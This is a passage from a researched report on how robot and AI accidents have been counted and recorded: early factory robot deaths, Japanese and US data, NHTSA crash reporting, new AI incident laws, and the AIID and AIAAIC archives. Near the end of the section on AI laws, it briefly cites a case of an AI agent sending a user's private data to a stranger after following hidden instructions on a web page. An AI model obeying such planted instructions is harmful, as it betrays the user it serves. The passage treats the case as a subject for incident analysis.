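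Robot counts in those years depended heavily on the definition of a robot. The CDC bulletin estimated that American workplaces had 6,200 industrial robots in 1982, or 22 per cent of the world total, which implies about 28,000 worldwide. In the same year Kawaguchi and colleagues put the number in Japan alone at more than 90,000. Japan's industrial standard classed even hand-operated manipulators and arms with a fixed sequence of movements as robots, while some Americans wanted to count only the more sophisticated kinds.

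The Japanese researchers' own working definition was narrower, requiring a powerful, freely moving arm under automatic control. They left driverless carriers for a later study. Layne searched death records for guided vehicles as well as the word "robot", and seven of the 41 deaths in that 2023 study involved mobile machines. Williams's death would fit easily into Layne's study, but perhaps not into the Japanese one.

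### How Urada became the first

The newspaper text reproduced in *Homicidial robot* calls Urada's death the first accident of its kind "reported in Japan". Later writers dropped both "reported" and "in Japan". They also had his name and a government account of the accident from December 1981, whereas the Williams case made news with the verdict in August 1983. Urada died after Williams, but his death became known abroad first. As late as May 1985, the International Labour Organization cited the Japanese accident when it warned about robots.

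Urada's story changed more in the retelling than Williams's did. *Beware of robots!*, a June 1982 item in the New Zealand newspaper The Press based on a British one, reported that a robot in a Japanese car factory "went beserk" and killed a man, probably Urada. According to Physorg.com, he failed to turn the robot off completely. According to IFLScience, a popular science website, he jumped a chain fence and switched the robot on by accident. *The Day the Steel Arm Moved* (2025), a blog post, gives his age as 35 instead of 37 and misdates the accident to 6 December 1981, perhaps because the authorities released the details that month. It also describes the arm hitting him in the head and killing him at once, whereas Fujimori reports that the arm pressed him in the back and ruptured his internal organs. The blow to the head is part of the popular version of Williams's death, so the blogger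 may have mixed up the two men.

Kawaguchi and colleagues may provide the best technical explanation in their description of a shaving-machine accident, whose unnamed victim may have been Urada. The worker noticed a fault in the machine, which was linked to a robot. He switched off the link, adjusted the machine by hand and switched the link on again. The robot's arm, which had been waiting behind him, extended fully and crushed him against the machine. If the worker was Urada, he started the robot himself, but he did so by completing a repair in what he probably thought was the proper order, not by bumping a switch or leaving the power on in haste.

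The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy gave a much stranger explanation in a 2013 book on AI and criminal law. In the passage IFLScience quotes, the robot mistook Urada for "a threat to its mission" and worked out that the best way to get rid of him was to shove him against the neighbouring machine. In their 2023 Atlantic essay, *Robots Are Already Killing People*, Schneier and Ottenheimer repeat the idea without questioning it. Neither the labour bureau's account nor Fujimori's includes any such reasoning, and an arm can resume its programmed stroke when a link closes without any notion of a threat. The error is serious in a book about criminal liability because it presents an interlock accident as something like a decision to kill.

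### An earlier death in Japan

Williams may not have been the first either. The Labour Ministry official's count of ten deaths in nine years, reported in the Los Angeles Times, dates from May 1987, so the period would have begun in spring 1978, about eight months before Williams died. If the first of the ten deaths occurred in those months, a Japanese worker whose name is not in the international record died before him.

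The nine-year period is only weak evidence of an earlier death. The official may have chosen it because it began with a death, or because the ministry's figures started then. The newspaper report gives no names or dates, and all ten deaths could have come after 1980. On the other hand, Fujimori, who discusses Urada's death at length, does not call it Japan's first. An earlier death could easily have gone unnoticed, because Japanese accident forms had no category for robots. Kawaguchi and colleagues suspected that many robot accidents had been counted among those involving ordinary powered machinery. They did not date the three robot accidents they described.

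A dated list of deaths from the ministry would settle which came first. The ministry's 14-page study of robot accidents, from February 1983, may contain one. Sanderson and colleagues list an English translation in their references but give no dates for the Japanese deaths.

Until someone finds such a list, the answer depends on what counts as a robot and where one looks.

| What counts | Earliest known death | What could change the answer |
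|---|---|---|
| Automated carts and storage machines as well as robot arms | Williams, 1979 | A Japanese death in 1978, or an older accident with automatic machinery that nobody called a robot |
| Only multi-purpose robot arms, worldwide | Urada, 1981 | An earlier date for one of the undated Japanese deaths |
| Only multi-purpose robot arms, in the United States | Die-casting operator, 1984 | Another death that went to court or into general accident files |

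On the narrow definition, NIOSH's original claim about 1984 may have been correct after all, and its correction in 2023 a change of definition.

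## Compulsory accident reports, for robots and for AI

Laws that require employers or manufacturers to report accidents bring in far more cases than investigators could visit. Japanese employers already had to report workplace injuries when factories there began buying robots in large numbers. But the forms had no category for robots, so in 1982 Kawaguchi and colleagues at the labour ministry's Research Institute of Industrial Safety could not tell from the reports how many people robots had hurt. They knew of several dozen accidents and near misses, but the official reports contained usable data on only a few.

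Large car factories had the most experience with robots. They had seen many malfunctions and had taken fairly thorough precautions, but they did not publish what had gone wrong, so a firm installing its first robot had to discover the problems for itself.

### Defining a robot by its danger

Kawaguchi and colleagues first had to decide which machines to study. Existing definitions classified robots by how they moved or how sophisticated their controls were. The researchers thought the sophistication of the controls hardly mattered for safety, because a crude arm and an advanced one can both start unexpectedly. Their working definition therefore covered any powerful, freely moving arm under automatic control and excluded manipulators that move only while a person operates them. A safety inspector could apply this definition on the factory floor without knowing how the program worked.

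As they had few accident reports, they turned to near misses. A questionnaire survey had collected 18, and the note gives the causes as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| When it happened | Near misses |
|---|---|
| Normal operation (two malfunctions, two careless approaches) | 4 |
| Teaching the robot its movements, or test runs | 6 |
| Manual operation | 3 |
| Inspection, adjustment or repair | 3 |
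| Other | 2 |

In the note's table, two thirds of the near misses happened while people were teaching, testing, steering or repairing the robot. The text instead attributes this share to automatic running. That is probably a mistake, since the note's conclusions put most of the danger in manual operation.

After a near miss, the person involved can usually describe what happened. But 18 cases is a small sample, and people may remember a robot's sudden movement better than their own carelessness. Other evidence also suggested that robots often moved unexpectedly. One car factory's list of faults included an arm that shot upwards after someone had switched off the hydraulic pressure. Factories reportedly had more than ten such unexpected movements a year. In a 1981 magazine survey, about three quarters of the answers gave an average time between robot failures of under 1,000 hours.

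The researchers then used fault tree analysis, which does not need accident statistics. The analyst starts with an injury, asks which conditions could combine to produce it, and repeats the question for each condition until only basic faults and actions remain. In one real accident they describe, a man climbed onto a conveyor to remove a faulty part while the robot stood still. A limit switch apparently tripped, and the arm pressed him down from behind. The injury required both a person within reach of the arm and a signal that started it, so removing either condition would have prevented it.

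Kawaguchi and colleagues also listed seven ways a robot can stand still, from an emergency stop to a pause while it waits for a signal from another machine. A waiting robot may look exactly like one that is switched off. A fault tree can reveal this kind of hazard before it kills anyone, but it cannot show which hazard is most common without data on how often each fault occurs.

### The Swedish accident rate

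The note's only accident rate for robots came from Sweden. A survey covering a metalworkers' union counted 15 accidents in the 30 months from January 1976 to June 1978, when about 270 robots were in use. Kawaguchi and colleagues converted the count into a yearly rate:

15 accidents ÷ 2.5 years = 6 accidents a year

270 robots ÷ 6 accidents a year = one accident a year for every 45 robots

In Japan, presses had the most accidents of any machine, at one a year for every 50 presses. By these figures, robots were slightly more dangerous than presses, although the Swedes had concluded from the same survey that robot accidents were rare. Both descriptions fit the data, because there were only fifteen accidents but also few robots.

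The comparison with presses is weak, and the researchers warned that conditions in the two countries differed. Chance could account for the gap. If accidents happen at random, a true rate anywhere between one per 27 robots and one per 80 could easily have produced 15 accidents. The two figures may also count different things. The Swedish survey included bruises and cuts, and the note does not state how serious an injury had to be to enter the Japanese press figure. A rate per machine also doesn't account for how many hours each machine ran or how many people worked beside it. The survey does suggest that accident rates for robots were in the same range as those for presses, which was reason enough to take the risk seriously.

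### What the 1983 ordinance changed

The labour ministry's June 1983 rules on fences and training also legally defined industrial robots. *Labor Law*, a review of that year's Japanese legislation by Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito, quotes the definition as machinery with a manipulator and "a memory system" that moves the manipulator automatically according to stored data. This is narrower than the researchers' test. An arm guided through a fixed sequence by mechanical stops could also crush a worker, but the stops might not count as a memory system.

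None of the amendments the three reviewers list adds robots to the accident reports. The reviewers thought the measures had come late, after robots had killed and injured workers. Hoshi and colleagues later found that the ordinance and Japan's industrial standards required different technical protection, and recommended changing the rules as robot technology developed.

### Forty-one deaths in the United States

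Four decades after the Japanese note, American researchers still had no code for robots. Layne searched the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. The compilers usually want at least two documents to confirm that a death was work-related, so there is little doubt that the deaths happened. Identifying which deaths involved robots was harder. The code for medical and X-ray equipment, for example, includes surgical robots along with many other machines.

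Layne therefore searched the written descriptions of deaths from 1992 to 2017. The search terms included "robot", "cobot" (a robot that works alongside people), "autonomous", "driverless", "self-driven", "laser guided", "bionic" and "exoskeleton". "Lifting arm" counted only alongside a machine such as a stamp press or die cast. Layne then read every match and discarded deaths that did not involve a robot, such as those where the description mentioned robots only as part of the victim's usual job.

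This left 41 deaths, or about three every two years. The word "robot" appeared in 36 of the descriptions. In 32 cases a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim, and at least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. Most of the victims worked in manufacturing and for large employers.

Layne believes the search missed some deaths. It did not include the terms "manipulator", "effector" or "autonomous mobile robot", and the Bureau removes brand names from the descriptions, so searching for well-known robot brands would not have helped. Some descriptions were also too brief to show whether a robot was involved.

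The length of the descriptions also affects the apparent trends. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 deaths from the first half of the period and 16 of the 22 from the second, but this increase may reflect more detailed reports rather than more dangerous maintenance. The Bureau greatly expanded the space for descriptions in 2011, and the share that named the type of robot rose from about half to nine tenths. The recorded number of deaths stayed nearly constant, but the true number could have fallen if short early descriptions left out robots more often.

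The Bureau was considering separate codes for robots when Layne wrote. These codes would make future searches easier, as long as the person who fills in or codes a report recognises the machine as a robot.

### Crashes with driving automation

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has tried to avoid this problem with a reporting scheme specifically for driving automation. Its 2021 order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a robotaxi, can do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to pay attention throughout.

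NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes on public roads. It covers only crashes in which the driving automation system was on, or someone tried to switch it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag inflated. For vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Companies must report less serious ADS crashes by the middle of the following month, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must still report certain crashes, such as those that involve no other vehicle.

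The company does not have to decide whether the automation contributed to the crash, so the files can include a robotaxi that another car rammed at a red light. This keeps companies from leaving out crashes that they blame on somebody else, but it also means that the reported crashes may include some that automation did not cause.

The order sets a low standard of evidence. A company has "notice" of a crash when it receives information from any source, including a customer, a newspaper or a lawsuit, and it must report the crash even if it has not verified the facts. According to NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company that later learns more must update its report but does not have to seek more information. NHTSA publishes the reports as submitted, except for some redactions and a few fields that it generates itself.

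This is reasonable for an early warning system. NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes deserve further investigation, and a company that had to verify everything first would report too late. In 2025, the agency extended its most urgent deadline from one day to five. *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA's 2026 request to extend the scheme, mentions complaints that the one-day rule made inaccurate reports more likely. NHTSA's own follow-up often began several days later anyway.

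Companies that report late or untruthfully risk fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. In August 2025 Claims Journal (2025) reported that NHTSA was looking into Tesla reports that had arrived "several months or more" after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a September letter to Tesla, confirms that the agency had opened an audit. NHTSA could spot the late reports because they give the date of the crash, but it could not detect unreported crashes this way.

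### What the crash files contain

At the time of its 2026 request, NHTSA had named 106 companies and expected 9,574 reports a year, including updates. About 3,700 would be first reports on Level 2 crashes and about 5,400 on ADS crashes. These planning estimates may be too high. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found only 2,668 ADS incidents in the files for 2021 to August 2026, about half of what NHTSA expects in a single year. Larger fleets could explain part of the difference.

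Duplicate reports used to be common because the order applied to vehicle makers, software developers and operators alike. NHTSA found that second reports on the same crash rarely helped its investigators and sometimes confused them. The 2025 version normally requires only one company to report, unless another has materially different information. For older crashes, the agency's incident number links many of the duplicates, including 139 groups of reports from Waymo and Transdev. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* matched reports by this number and then found only five more pairs. The reports in each pair referred to each other in their written descriptions, so such pairs would be harder to find if a company had redacted the descriptions.

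Inconsistent coding causes more trouble than duplicates do. When a Waymo car has no driver, the company enters "None" as the driver type. Cruise, a rival robotaxi firm, never used "None" and entered a remote operator instead, so a search for "None" returns mostly Waymo crashes. Depending on the definition, the files contain 456 or 576 driverless crashes for 2021 to 2024. Before the 2025 amendment, some companies also reported ADS vehicles as Level 2 and vice versa.

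Many records contain blanks. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study that predicts the severity of ADS crashes, kept 1,477 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 after removing records with invalid injury labels or missing variables. It measured severity with the field "Highest Injury Severity Alleged", which mixes confirmed injuries with claims. A model trained on this field learns to predict the reported severity, and reports may exaggerate or miss injuries.

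The companies also differ in how much they know about crashes. Some cars transmit data to the manufacturer as soon as an airbag inflates. Other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. NHTSA warns that companies with better data may report more crashes for this reason alone. The order also does not require companies to report fleet size or distance driven, so the files contain no measure of exposure to crash risk.

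Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description. These are often the fields most relevant to the cause of a crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes with Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the explanation of why the cars had stopped.

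### Forms that still miss the technology

Before the order, NHTSA collected quarterly reports from manufacturers about deaths and injuries linked to alleged defects. These reports did not identify vehicles with ADS or Level 2 systems, so the agency, much like the Japanese robot researchers, could not pick out the cases involving the technology it wanted to study.

Adding a field does not always solve this. Texas police record a vehicle's level of automation after a crash. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) reports that between March 2023 and July 2024, officers recorded automation in only 4,645 vehicles, or 0.23 per cent of those involved, far below what insurance industry data suggest. For almost half of the 4,645, the level was unknown. An officer at the roadside cannot easily see which features a car has, and the study found no state that lists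 them in its vehicle registrations. A blank in the Texas data is therefore poor evidence that a car had no automation.

US medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes the reports public. Each report gives the device's brand, maker and a product code for its type. Some codes are narrow enough to indicate AI software, but others cover devices both with and without it. Researchers can also search the reports for devices on the FDA's published list of authorised AI-enabled devices. A match shows that the device contains AI, but not that the AI caused the incident. For example, the search would include a report of a scanner with AI image processing that burned a patient because a cable overheated.

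### Reporting duties in AI laws

Newer laws apply specifically to AI. Mengesha and colleagues found that as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents. They evidently did not count NHTSA's order, which is limited to driving.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
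| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

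As adopted in 2024, the EU Act set Article 55 to apply from 2 August 2025 and Article 73 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in 2027.

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues object that it leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The American laws are much narrower. Mengesha and colleagues report that these laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. A suicide that a chatbot had encouraged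 could count as a serious incident in the EU, but would probably fall outside SB 53.

Under Article 73, unlike NHTSA's order, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadlines above. This should produce fewer irrelevant reports than NHTSA receives, but it leaves the first judgement about cause to the company with the most to lose. The provider must also investigate the incident, and NHTSA's crash order has no comparable duty. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Compliance will depend on the authorities, since outsiders will seldom know that an incident has occurred.

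The public will see little of these reports. EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish them, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Neither American law requires individual reports to be published, though California's emergency office is to release anonymised summaries from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it prevents the kind of checking that exposed the inconsistent coding of driverless crashes in NHTSA's files. If two AI developers describe the same failure differently, only the authority will be able to notice.

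The reports will also need room for more than one cause. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) consider an AI agent that sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. The page is one cause, and the developer's failure to filter such instructions is another. A form with a single box for the cause would record only one of them. The researchers propose separate categories for the system's design, the circumstances in which it was working, and errors in how it understood or carried out its task. To tell these apart, investigators may need the agent's activity log, its written reasoning and details of the tools it used. Some of this is too sensitive for a public report, so the researchers recommend that developers keep it and give it to investigators on request.

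## Archives built by editors from press reports

Authorities in the EU, California and New York will publish few of the AI incident reports they receive, so everyone else still depends on collections of published material. Human editors maintain the two best-known archives, the AIID and the AIAAIC repository. Charlie Pownall founded the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository in 2019.

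The AI Incident Database (AIID) was modeled on aviation incident records. According to its page on inclusion criteria, American aviation records combine flight logs with expert investigations, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The AIID has no flight logs or investigators. Its editors read what others have published and decide whether it describes an incident.

### A collection that began with web searches

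According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant, Sam Yoon, assembled most of the early archive. Yoon started from links gathered by two AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson, and used them to find keywords for Google searches. Yoon opened the promising results on the first three pages, kept those with good information about an event, and left out cases that were hypothetical or academic or had caused no real harm.

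This method mostly finds events that journalists have already made well known. Keywords from a famous case lead to similar cases, and English keywords lead to English pages, so a Korean factory accident covered only by a local paper would probably have been missed. The database's maintainers therefore asked readers to treat the collection as representative of "public incidents", not of everything known to have gone wrong.

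The early lists also overlapped. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), Sean McGregor, who started the AIID, thanks Pownall and Patrick Hall, who kept a third list, for collecting many of the database's incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that AIAAIC was still listed as the submitter of 25 AIID incidents in May 2024. A case that appears in both archives may therefore come from a single list or newspaper article, so appearing in both doesn't confirm it.

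### From article to record

The AIID stores an article and the event it describes as separate records. In version 2 of their guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor call the article a "report" and the editors' summary of the event an "incident ID". When someone submits an article, the editor saves its wording unchanged and searches the archive for the event. If the event is already there, the article becomes another report under the same incident. For example, if one article describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and another covers a regulator's later investigation, the archive should show one incident with two reports.

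A new event gets its own incident ID, a title, a date and a neutral description of about 500 characters. Separate fields name the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system to use), the parties harmed and the systems involved.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded the archive in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* and found 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with one to 58 reports per incident. The number of reports is a poor measure of how much attention a case received. One frequent submitter told them that the search for more articles ended when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

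To decide whether an event belongs in the archive, editors ask five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is an AI system identifiable?
3. Did that system help to cause the event?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

An editor does not need to know the exact model, but a source must establish that AI was involved. Atherton and McGregor warn against naming OpenAI or another developer merely because its products are common or the output looks familiar. An editor who required a source for AI involvement would have had trouble listing generative AI as the system behind the fictitious citations in the Nebraska court brief.

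Editors apply the but-for test for causation to a system's omissions and delegated authority as well as to its actions and outputs. If a company collects staff data to train an AI model and then exposes the data through misconfigured access controls, the event is outside the archive's scope because AI played no part in the leak.

Editors normally reject service outages, errors that nobody acted on, and test failures with no consequences outside the test. They don't require severe harm. For example, a court filing that somebody later had to correct can qualify.

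For each record, at least one source must support the essential event, and one good newspaper article can be enough. The editor must also be able to express any uncertainty without turning the record into speculation.

### Sources, dates and "allegedly"

The guide ranks the sources on which an editor can found a new record:

1. a public primary document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing, an official investigation or a company's own disclosure
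2. an independent report that makes its sourcing clear
3. a specialised or local source with facts found nowhere else
4. a first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it

Among sources of similar quality, editors prefer the earliest that is free to read.

A court filing can be strong evidence of what a plaintiff alleges but weak evidence of what happened. The ranking doesn't capture this difference, because it places complaints and official investigations together in the top rank. Atherton and McGregor therefore ask editors to consider whether a source comes from the developer, the injured party, a regulator or a journalist, and they recommend combining official documents with independent reporting.

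The incident date should be the day of the harmful event or, for a long episode, the day harm first occurred. If that day is unknown, editors use the date of a lawsuit, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and finally the publication date of the article they started from. A chart of AIID incidents by year can therefore count some accidents in the year they happened and others in the year of a much later lawsuit.

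Some events have no clear date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. Paeth and colleagues write that it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm to the families ended. It is also debatable whether the scandal was one incident or a separate incident for each family. The archive has one main entry for it.

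The wording of titles and descriptions is meant to reflect how much the sources establish.

| What the sources establish | Wording in the AIID |
|---|---|
| Someone makes an allegation or files a lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| A company admits the event but no wider wrongdoing | Direct statement of the event, caution about disputed causes or harm |
| A court or regulator finds a violation | Direct statement of the finding |
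| The parties settle without an admission | The wrongdoing remains "alleged" |
| People dispute whether AI made a video | The judgement is attributed to whoever made it |

When later reporting undermines a central claim, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged, editors should stop adding material to the record or rewrite it to show the doubt, even if they don't remove it. They should also note any change to what an incident covers.

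Such corrections don't change existing copies of the data. Researchers usually work from a snapshot of the archive, as Richards and colleagues did, so a study published in 2025 will still count an incident that editors delete in 2026.

### The 1984 robot death under the five questions

The die-casting operator's death in Michigan, which NIOSH investigated on site, is a useful test because so much is known about it.

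| Question | Michigan, July 1984 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specific event | A robot pinned an operator against a steel pole | Passes |
| Identifiable AI system | A Unimate that repeated a 27-step program | Doubtful, probably fails |
| AI helped to cause it | The robot clearly did | Passes only if the robot counts as AI |
| Harm | The man died five days later | Passes |
| Adequate evidence | A federal agency inspected the machine and interviewed workers | Passes |

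Atherton and McGregor define AI by capabilities "commonly associated with human intelligence", such as perception, prediction, reasoning and the use of language. NIOSH's reports do not describe the Unimate as having any such capability.

Rejecting the case seems the better reading of the guide, which requires AI capabilities to play a meaningful part in the wider system. But an editor who regards every robot as AI might accept it. The guide's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include sensors, rules, mechanical parts and human operators, and the archive has taken in many stories about robots. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student project, found that robots and self-driving cars were among the archive's most prominent subjects between 2015 and 2018.

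If an editor did accept it, the rest of the record would be easy to write. The date would be 21 July, when the robot pinned him, not the day he died. The title could state the accident without "allegedly". The description would leave out any explanation of why he had entered the robot's working area, because the guide excludes speculation about motives.

So the archive would probably exclude a death that is supported by better evidence than most of its entries. The case would probably qualify if a camera and image-recognition software had guided the same arm. The five questions mainly select for subject matter, so an event's inclusion doesn't mean that the evidence for it is strong.

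### The AIAAIC repository

AIAAIC has a wider scope. Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago (2023), in *When Artificial Intelligence Fails*, interviewed the people behind four AI incident collections, including Pownall. They describe four kinds of AIAAIC entry. An incident is a sudden event that becomes public and causes, or could cause, disruption, loss or a crisis. An issue is a concern raised publicly without evidence of an incident or recognised harm. The other two kinds are systems, including how an organisation governs them, and datasets shown to be inaccurate, biased or intrusive.

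Pownall's team finds cases through Google Alerts, newsletters and a public form. An entry goes through six steps: detection, assessment, classification, summary, approval by the managing editor, and publication. A trusted mainstream outlet such as Reuters or the Financial Times must have reported the story; coverage in the technical press alone is not enough.

This rule probably keeps out many rumours, since such outlets employ people to check facts. It also excludes incidents that the outlets choose not to cover. A well-documented failure that interests only engineers may never qualify, whereas the AIID could accept it based on a recall notice or a specialist's report.

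| | AIID | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Incidents and controversies around AI, algorithms and automation |
| Preferred source | Official documents, then independent reporting | Trusted mainstream media |
| Who can submit | Anyone, even anonymously | Anyone who gives an email address |
| Fields the other lacks | Harmed parties | Country, sector, purpose of the system |
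| Size in September 2024 | 759 incidents | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues |

Rodrigues and colleagues found no detailed procedure for contesting an entry in any of the four collections. AIAAIC came closest, with an address for complaints and a promise to publish the decisions. But its managing editor both approves the entries and judges the complaints about them.

### What audits found

The archives depend on a small number of people. Agarwal and Nene counted 657 AIID incidents in May 2024 and found that four named people had submitted about half of them. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, submitted 149. The eight websites that supplied the most reports all publish in English, with The Guardian first at 143.

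The totals depend partly on what the editors work on. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents in which police had used ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suspected that this reflected the interests of a small team of editors. Chen and colleagues attributed a fall in reports in 2022 to a limitation in data collection. Someone who saw only the yearly totals might think that AI had become safer.

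Large American companies appear often, but none dominates. In Agarwal and Nene's count, Tesla was the most frequent deployer with 39 incidents, or 6 per cent, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. Richards and colleagues checked for 16 large technology companies, including Tesla and OpenAI, and found that at least one had developed or deployed the system in 35 per cent of incidents. The ranking has since changed, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent.

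These counts take no account of exposure or press interest, so they cannot show whether big companies' products are more dangerous.

The geographical imbalance is clearer in AIAAIC, which records each incident's country. The United States accounted for 424 of 905 incidents, or 47 per cent. Britain and China came next with about 6 per cent each. The AIID has no country field, so researchers would have to read the entries to make the same calculation.

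Both archives are also more likely to include sudden events than gradual harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's collection, notes that a growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. In every case it examined, the account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, never from a child.

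Auditors have also questioned whether some entries are AI incidents. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) cites examples from AIAAIC that include smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI and industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, neither of which an AI system produced.

The criticism is only partly fair, because AIAAIC is meant to cover controversies around AI, such as pollution from an AI company's data centre. The entries become a problem when a researcher counts them as AI failures. The AIID's but-for test would probably exclude both.

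The AIID also has doubtful entries. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 chatbot entries for 2025, and some were safety tests or composite stories, including one composite based on a warning by the American Psychological Association. Under the 2026 guide, editors would presume against including such material unless it documented a concrete event. The entries also vary greatly in size. Some concerned a single person, but Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate that the 12 covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations.

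### Few companies respond

Since 2023, the AIID's editors have tagged reports that contain a response to an incident. They hoped developers and deployers would explain what had gone wrong and supply some of the technical detail that press articles lack.

Richards and colleagues found 163 reports tagged as responses, covering 48 incidents. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had issued on its own initiative. The rest recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or quoted companies' answers to journalists and regulators. (One passage in the study gives the total as 64, but another says that 97 per cent of the tagged responses did not meet the study's definition, which fits 163.)

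The five company responses included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had published racist messages, and a "Field Incident Report" from the company behind a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy. None contained enough technical detail for other engineers to learn from, and no company appeared to have submitted its own response to the archive.

Atherton and McGregor's 2026 guide defines a response more broadly, as any concrete action taken because of the incident, including action by a court, a regulator or the person harmed. This definition fits what editors had been tagging. It also means the number of responses counted could rise steeply without any company becoming more open.

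### Entries as evidence of how society responds

Richards and colleagues accept that press reports rarely explain how a system failed. They propose using the archive to study what people do afterwards, since an article can still be a good record of who complained, who apologised and who demanded a law.

Their main example is a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, which learned in October 2023 of reports that AI-generated nude images of female students were circulating. Some students and staff reportedly said they had seen the pictures in private chats, but the police recovered none. The AIID nevertheless holds 21 tagged responses to the case. Parents organised meetings, the school promised to teach students about AI misuse, state politicians committed to new legislation, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The record is strong evidence of what people did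 once they believed the reports, but fairly weak evidence of what the images were or who made them.

Some of the study's broader conclusions have less support. Richards and colleagues argue that knowing who is responsible does not make a response more likely. The same organisation built and operated the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response. That is about 16 of 48 incidents, compared with an expected 22, and chance could easily produce such a gap.

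Incidents with no known developer or deployer were three times as common among incidents with responses as in the archive overall, a difference too large to be due to chance. Most of these incidents involve deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), and editors had tagged the reactions of victims and lawmakers as responses. The difference therefore reflects public anger about deepfakes and is weak evidence of whether companies take responsibility for their products.

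The study also contrasts two reactions by Microsoft. The company wrote a blog post after Tay offended users, but opened a formal inquiry within a month in a case where an organisation was harmed. Richards and colleagues rightly call the evidence for such a pattern tentative, since they compare so few cases.

### Should an archive record allegations?

The AIID's editors acknowledge that the archive does not "independently adjudicate every factual claim". *When AI Systems Fail*, the statement with which the non-profit Partnership on AI launched the database, gives the basic reason for publishing anyway: developers can't avoid repeating failures they have never heard of. Paeth and colleagues add that aviation and computer security keep registers despite similar uncertainty about the facts.

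The comparison with aviation is only partly convincing, because aviation's registers rely on investigators. A stronger argument for recording incidents before a verdict is that proof can take years. If editors had waited for a verdict on Robert Williams's death at Ford's Flat Rock plant, their archive would have had no entry for it for more than four years, while factories were buying robots.

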